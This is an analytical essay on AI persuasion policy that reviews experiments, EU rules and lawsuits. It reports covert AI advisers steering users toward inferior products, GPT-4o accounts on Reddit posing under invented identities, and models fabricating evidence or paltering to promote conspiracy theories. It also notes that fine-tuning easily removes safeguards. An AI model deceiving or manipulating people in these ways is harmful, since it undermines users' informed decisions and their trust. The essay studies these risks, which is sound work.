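Even a tiny effect can matter if it reaches enough people, as a second calculation with Kalla's figures illustrates. If a campaign gets 1.7% of its targets into an open conversation that moves each of them by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect across all targets is about 0.006 standard deviations. If half of the same people use an assistant that covertly moves its users by 0.034, the average is 0.017, almost three times as much. The gap is narrower on the two-answer question, with averages of 0.5 percentage points for the assistant and 0.36 for the campaign. The assistant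 would match the campaign if it reached between a fifth and two fifths of the targets, depending on the measure.

The companies that supply AI assistants can exploit this, but campaigns can't, because they don't run the assistants people use. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small nudges, such as presenting facts selectively, can compound into significant influence. This is plausible for a system that people consult daily, but the paper doesn't measure the effect, and Kalla's eight weeks on a single topic produced very little influence that could compound.

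### People who ask for advice

Burtell and Woodside could reply to the sceptics that the shortage of attention is a problem for political texting but not for AI persuasion in general. Campaigns have to interrupt people, but an AI companion or assistant is already there when its user wants to talk, and the user may trust it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied attachment to models that behave as though they wanted a relationship with the user. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reports that participants followed over time sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, a pattern the talk's summary compares to addiction. Attachment was strongest with models that sought a relationship moderately. A company that tried only to maximize return visits could therefore end up with users who keep returning to a product they like less and less.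 As with Xiaoice's long conversations, though, this does not show that attached users adopt a companion's opinions.

The evidence about advice is more direct. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people ordinary decisions to make, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best. Some participants consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others consulted one with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden instruction shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. More than three quarters of the participants still called the misleading advisers helpful.

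This adviser and Kalla's chatbot both hid their aims, but their effects were very different. The most likely reason is that people came to the adviser with a question and probably had no firm view about fitness trackers, while Kalla's chatbot argued, unasked, against an opinion its users already held. The decisions in the advice experiment were also hypothetical, so a bad choice had no real consequences, and people may be more careful with their own money.

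People can also ask chatbots for political advice. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a Princeton research centre, notes that ChatGPT may remember where someone works and take that into account when the person asks whom to vote for. An undecided voter who asks that question is more like the shopper choosing a fitness tracker than the participants in Kalla's experiment.

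The paper's prediction about paid recommendations also matters most for advice. Burtell and Woodside expected companion chatbots to carry advertising, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* raises the possibility that companies will sell control over a model's biases to the highest bidder. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) write in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that the incentive is growing as people use language models to find things on the web. The advice experiment suggests that hidden promotion would work, since its inferior options included an oversold product and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. Users can discount a visible advertisement beside an honest answer, but a paid recommendation inside the answer looks like advice.

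### Accounts that imitate a crowd

Burtell and Woodside also predicted that automated accounts would make ideas look more popular than they are. Researchers now discuss this danger as "AI swarms", large numbers of coordinated accounts that pass for independent people. These accounts don't need anyone to agree to a conversation, so they avoid part of the attention problem.

Known attempts at AI persuasion have mostly failed to find an audience. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations using its models described five, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, but Tadepalli doubts they changed anyone's mind.

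These cases probably make such operations look weaker than they are, because an operation that nobody detects can't appear in a report. They also don't test Burtell and Woodside's prediction very well. Someone can scroll past a hundred fake posts, find none of them convincing, and still think that many people hold the view they express. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people what they think others believe, as well as what they believe themselves.

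A covert experiment on Reddit had more success. Researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Linch reports that the accounts seem to have changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of real users. In OpenAI's tests, contractors who rated GPT-4o's written arguments had placed it at about the 78th percentile. The researchers ended the project after an ethical backlash.

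The forum's members had not signed up for a study and received no payment, so the result answers part of the sceptics' objection. But they had asked for counterarguments, which makes them unusually receptive. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Burtell and Woodside thought a machine's lack of first-hand experience would limit its power to persuade, but these accounts got around that limit by inventing the experience. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed the comments, which moderators had released with Reddit's permission. It is hard to know how much of the success came from the invented identities rather than the arguments, because an experiment that isolated the effect of the lies would raise the same ethical objections.

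### Spread and dependence

Burtell and Woodside's argument about losing control holds only if persuasive machines spread until they have most of society's persuasive power and people's beliefs follow the machines.

AI has spread widely, but mostly as a tool for tasks other than persuasion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their own sample of 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity. This reach gives a supplier the opportunity to persuade, but the supplier has to use it. Rival assistants might also offset one another's influence, so the premise about persuasive power depends at least as much on how concentrated the market is as on how persuasive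 any model is.

People seem to rely on AI's judgement when they have asked for it. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that 86% of participants in an Anthropic study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. Following good advice is sensible, so the 86% figure does not in itself show excessive trust. The failure to acknowledge the influence is more worrying for the argument about control, because people can't decide to resist an influence they don't notice.

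Dependence may also grow without any attachment. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned participants to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, met more people in person, and described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. If everyday use has the opposite effect, a person who asks an assistant instead of a colleague also misses whatever else the colleague would have said. The assistant's share of the influence on that person would then rise even if it never tried to persuade anyone. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact, not beliefs, so this claim about influence is a conjecture.

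## The responses the paper considered and how they have fared

*Artificial Influence* considers prohibiting AI persuasion, making AI systems identify themselves, making them truthful, and using the law against companies whose systems deceive people. The European Union has since enacted a ban and a disclosure requirement, and researchers have tested labels, warnings and accuracy instructions in experiments.

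### Prohibition

Banning all AI persuasion would avoid the problem but outlaw much of AI, because almost anything can change someone's mind, including a film recommendation or a search result. A narrower ban would leave loopholes. Burtell and Woodside show how broad persuasion can be with the example of Thailand's government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of the country.

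Burtell and Woodside also consider restricting powerful systems to a few governments or companies that seem responsible. But few countries apart from China can filter foreign internet traffic, so a national restriction would not stop a foreign campaign. An international restriction would require governments to accept each other as trusted users, which is unlikely. A universal moratorium with strong enforcement would not require that trust, but it would again outlaw too much.

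The EU chose a narrow ban, which has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
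4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission cites the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. Burtell and Woodside's definition does not depend on intent either, but unlike the ban, it does not take account of the method. The ban does not cover emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate, or false information that a model makes up by accident, provided the supplier has warned users that this can happen. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*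 reports that the Commission considers AI-personalized advertising "not inherently manipulative".

The harm condition probably excludes most of what researchers have measured. An AI adviser that secretly steers someone towards an overpriced fitness tracker has deceived that person, but the loss may be too small to count. It is also unclear what significant harm a voter suffers when a chatbot changes their vote with selected facts. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that automated profiling for political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm. The damage that manipulation does to someone's autonomy, which El-Sayed and colleagues call a process harm, is not enough by itself to meet the condition. The EU has avoided outlawing much of AI, but its rule has the loopholes that Burtell and Woodside expected.

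AI developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the four categories of risk that the company tracked before releasing a model. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying it would instead handle persuasion through measures such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold is a model that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Both companies revise these documents often, so their 2025 positions may change.

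### Identification

One way to identify AI is disclosure, which means telling people they are dealing with a machine. Another is detection, which means analysing a finished text to estimate whether a machine wrote it. Watermarking makes detection easier by hiding a statistical pattern in the text as the model writes it.

In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into favoured and unfavoured ones at every step, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured ones. Anyone with the key can then count them. Suppose that half the words in ordinary text would be favoured by chance, and that a text of *T* words contains a share *p* of them. The strength of the evidence for a watermark is

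z = (p − 0.5) · √T / 0.5

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above chance. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, a message of 294 words, the AI's average against the debaters, scores about 5.1. Ordinary text would score that high less than once in a million messages. A message of 54 words scores only 2.2, which ordinary text would reach about once in 70. Watermarks therefore work worst on short posts, which is what a network of fake accounts would mostly write, and paraphrasing can weaken them further.

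When Burtell and Woodside wrote, the EU had only proposed a disclosure duty. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, along with rules on marking and labelling. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes them:

- Suppliers must design chatbots so that people learn from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.
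- Suppliers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Organizations and professionals who use AI must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control.

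Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the substance of the transparency duties did not change.

The labelling rule has obvious gaps. It exempts people who post AI-generated text in a personal capacity, and a campaign could avoid it by having a knowledgeable employee review each post. The European Commission expects transparency to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Kovalchuk argues in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026) that the rules can help but cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies.

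Burtell and Woodside's more basic doubt was that AI may persuade people even when they know it is AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the group's support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so even at the favourable end of that range the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect.

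Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people have firm views, and they labelled the AI an expert, which may have made it sound more credible. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. Other studies have found larger penalties for labelling arguments as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled this way. But how persuasive people judge an argument to be can differ from its effect on them, which is what Gallegos and colleagues measured.

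Users also can't tell from an AI label what the system is trying to do. Kalla's covert chatbot and the adviser that promoted inferior products could both have disclosed that they were AI while hiding their aims. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about aims. Before a conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

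The researchers ran two experiments with a combined 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of fifteen political questions in the second. Without a warning, participants' attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points toward the side the AI argued for. Warnings reduced this movement by 48.1% and did not significantly reduce overall trust in generative AI. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional effect. In the second experiment alone, the general warning's effect was borderline (p = 0.053), so the evidence for it comes mainly from the first experiment and the combined estimate.

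This is the most encouraging result for identification, and it suggests that the EU requires disclosure of the less useful fact. But the difference in results may not be due entirely to the wording, because Gallegos and colleagues used single messages and Orchinik and Rand used conversations. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas someone who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it. The warning may also make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones, a question Orchinik and Rand leave for future work.

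### Truthful AI

Burtell and Woodside consider truthfulness a promising way to limit the worst problems. They draw on Owain Evans and colleagues' *Truthful AI* (2021), which distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what the system believes). An honest system can still say false things if its beliefs are wrong. Burtell and Woodside also worry that rewarding honesty could produce models that deceive themselves or whose lies are harder to identify.

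Evans and colleagues distinguish a narrow standard of truthfulness from a broad one. The narrow standard requires a system to avoid false statements that it could feasibly have recognized as too likely to be false. The broad standard also requires it to be informative, avoid overconfidence, and not mislead people with true statements. The broad standard is more desirable but harder to enforce. Either would need exceptions for fiction, white lies and perhaps a psychiatrist's lie to a patient in danger.

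There are two ways to check compliance. Certification examines how developers built a system and how likely it is to be truthful. Adjudication checks a system's statements after it has made them, and other AI systems could help by warning people about false or deceptive passages.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the narrow standard in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They rated their belief again after talking with a model that argued either for or against the theory. The table shows the average changes, in points.

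| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

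GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting the theory by about two thirds without reducing its ability to argue against conspiracies. In 14.8% of those conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, the failures account for about two fifths of the reduction and weaker arguments for the rest.

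Anyone who wants to mislead people will leave such an instruction out, so a truthfulness rule has to be built into the model. The last study suggests developers can do this. The researchers told the models they could invent evidence, and Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly went along. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points on average. A certifier could run the same test on every new model before release.

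The narrow standard still leaves a large loophole. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as across all its conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A model can emphasize suggestive facts, omit context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find nothing wrong. Only the broad standard covers paltering, and enforcing it means judging whole arguments, on which honest people often disagree. Judging them was relatively easy here because 91% of the theories were false, but policy disputes seldom have a correct answer to check against.

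Adjudication did well in one respect. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. But the researchers corrected participants immediately and had a complete record of the first model's claims. People misled by a chatbot in private usually have no such help. Participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy, at least in the first two studies, so they had little reason to look for a correction.

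The last study also counts against Burtell and Woodside's worry that false beliefs will spread more easily. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the AI argued against it. It rose by less than 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for it, and neither rise was clearly distinguishable from chance. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a falsehood from person to person but would not help much if the AI spoke to each of them directly.

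### Legal remedies

If people could win damages when an AI system deceived them, companies would have a reason to make their systems truthful. Burtell and Woodside also consider regulation, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive advertising, but doubt that rules written for advertisements will suit assistants. Their example is puffery, exaggerated praise such as "this is the best product ever". The commission does not evaluate such claims, presumably because buyers recognize and discount them. But a buyer may take the same sentence seriously from an assistant they trust. The experiment with hidden product promotion supports this, since most participants found even the misleading advisers helpful. Truthfulness rules would not cover puffery either, because "best" is too vague to be false.

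Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case that had succeeded. In the best-known case since then, Megan Garcia sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others. Settlements can change how companies behave, but without a verdict they leave open whether a company is liable for what its chatbot persuades someone to do.

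State governments, as well as families, have now sued. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, Tech Policy Press reported that October. They make a conventional claim about marketing, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The allegation about delusions comes closest to persuasion in Burtell and Woodside's sense, because it concerns a system changing or reinforcing its users' beliefs. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

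These cases involve severe injuries to identifiable people, which courts are used to handling. Someone whose political opinions have shifted by a few points has no comparable injury to show, and may not know that anything happened. Liability therefore misses much the same harms as the EU's ban does.

### Proliferation

All these restrictions work only if they apply to whoever runs the system. Burtell and Woodside point out that training a leading model cost millions of dollars even in 2020, which was too much for hobbyists but not for companies, governments, many universities or perhaps some terrorist groups. Running a model that has already been trained and released costs far less. They estimated that anyone could run an open model the size of GPT-3 on rented hardware for less than $20 an hour. A thief could also copy a closed model over the internet, which isn't possible with uranium or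 centrifuges.

Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither figure measures persuasion, but even a seven-month lag would put today's open-weight models level with the closed models of about May 2026, and AI had already beaten the champion debaters by April. Persuasion may require a less capable model than that, since a reward model lifted a small open-weight model to the level of a much larger one.

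Safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove. Costello and colleagues removed the safeguards from GPT-4o, a closed model, using only further training, and the resulting version promoted conspiracy theories. A company can refuse to host an altered closed model, but it cannot stop people from running an altered open-weight model on their own machines.

Proliferation does less to weaken rules for the large assistants, because someone who downloads a model gets its persuasive ability but not the audience of a large assistant. The companies that already have hundreds of millions of users are also the easiest for regulators to find and fine. Fake accounts and foreign campaigns are harder to regulate. Measures that help the listener, such as warnings and AI systems that check other systems' claims, are probably more useful against them because they don't depend on the persuader's cooperation.
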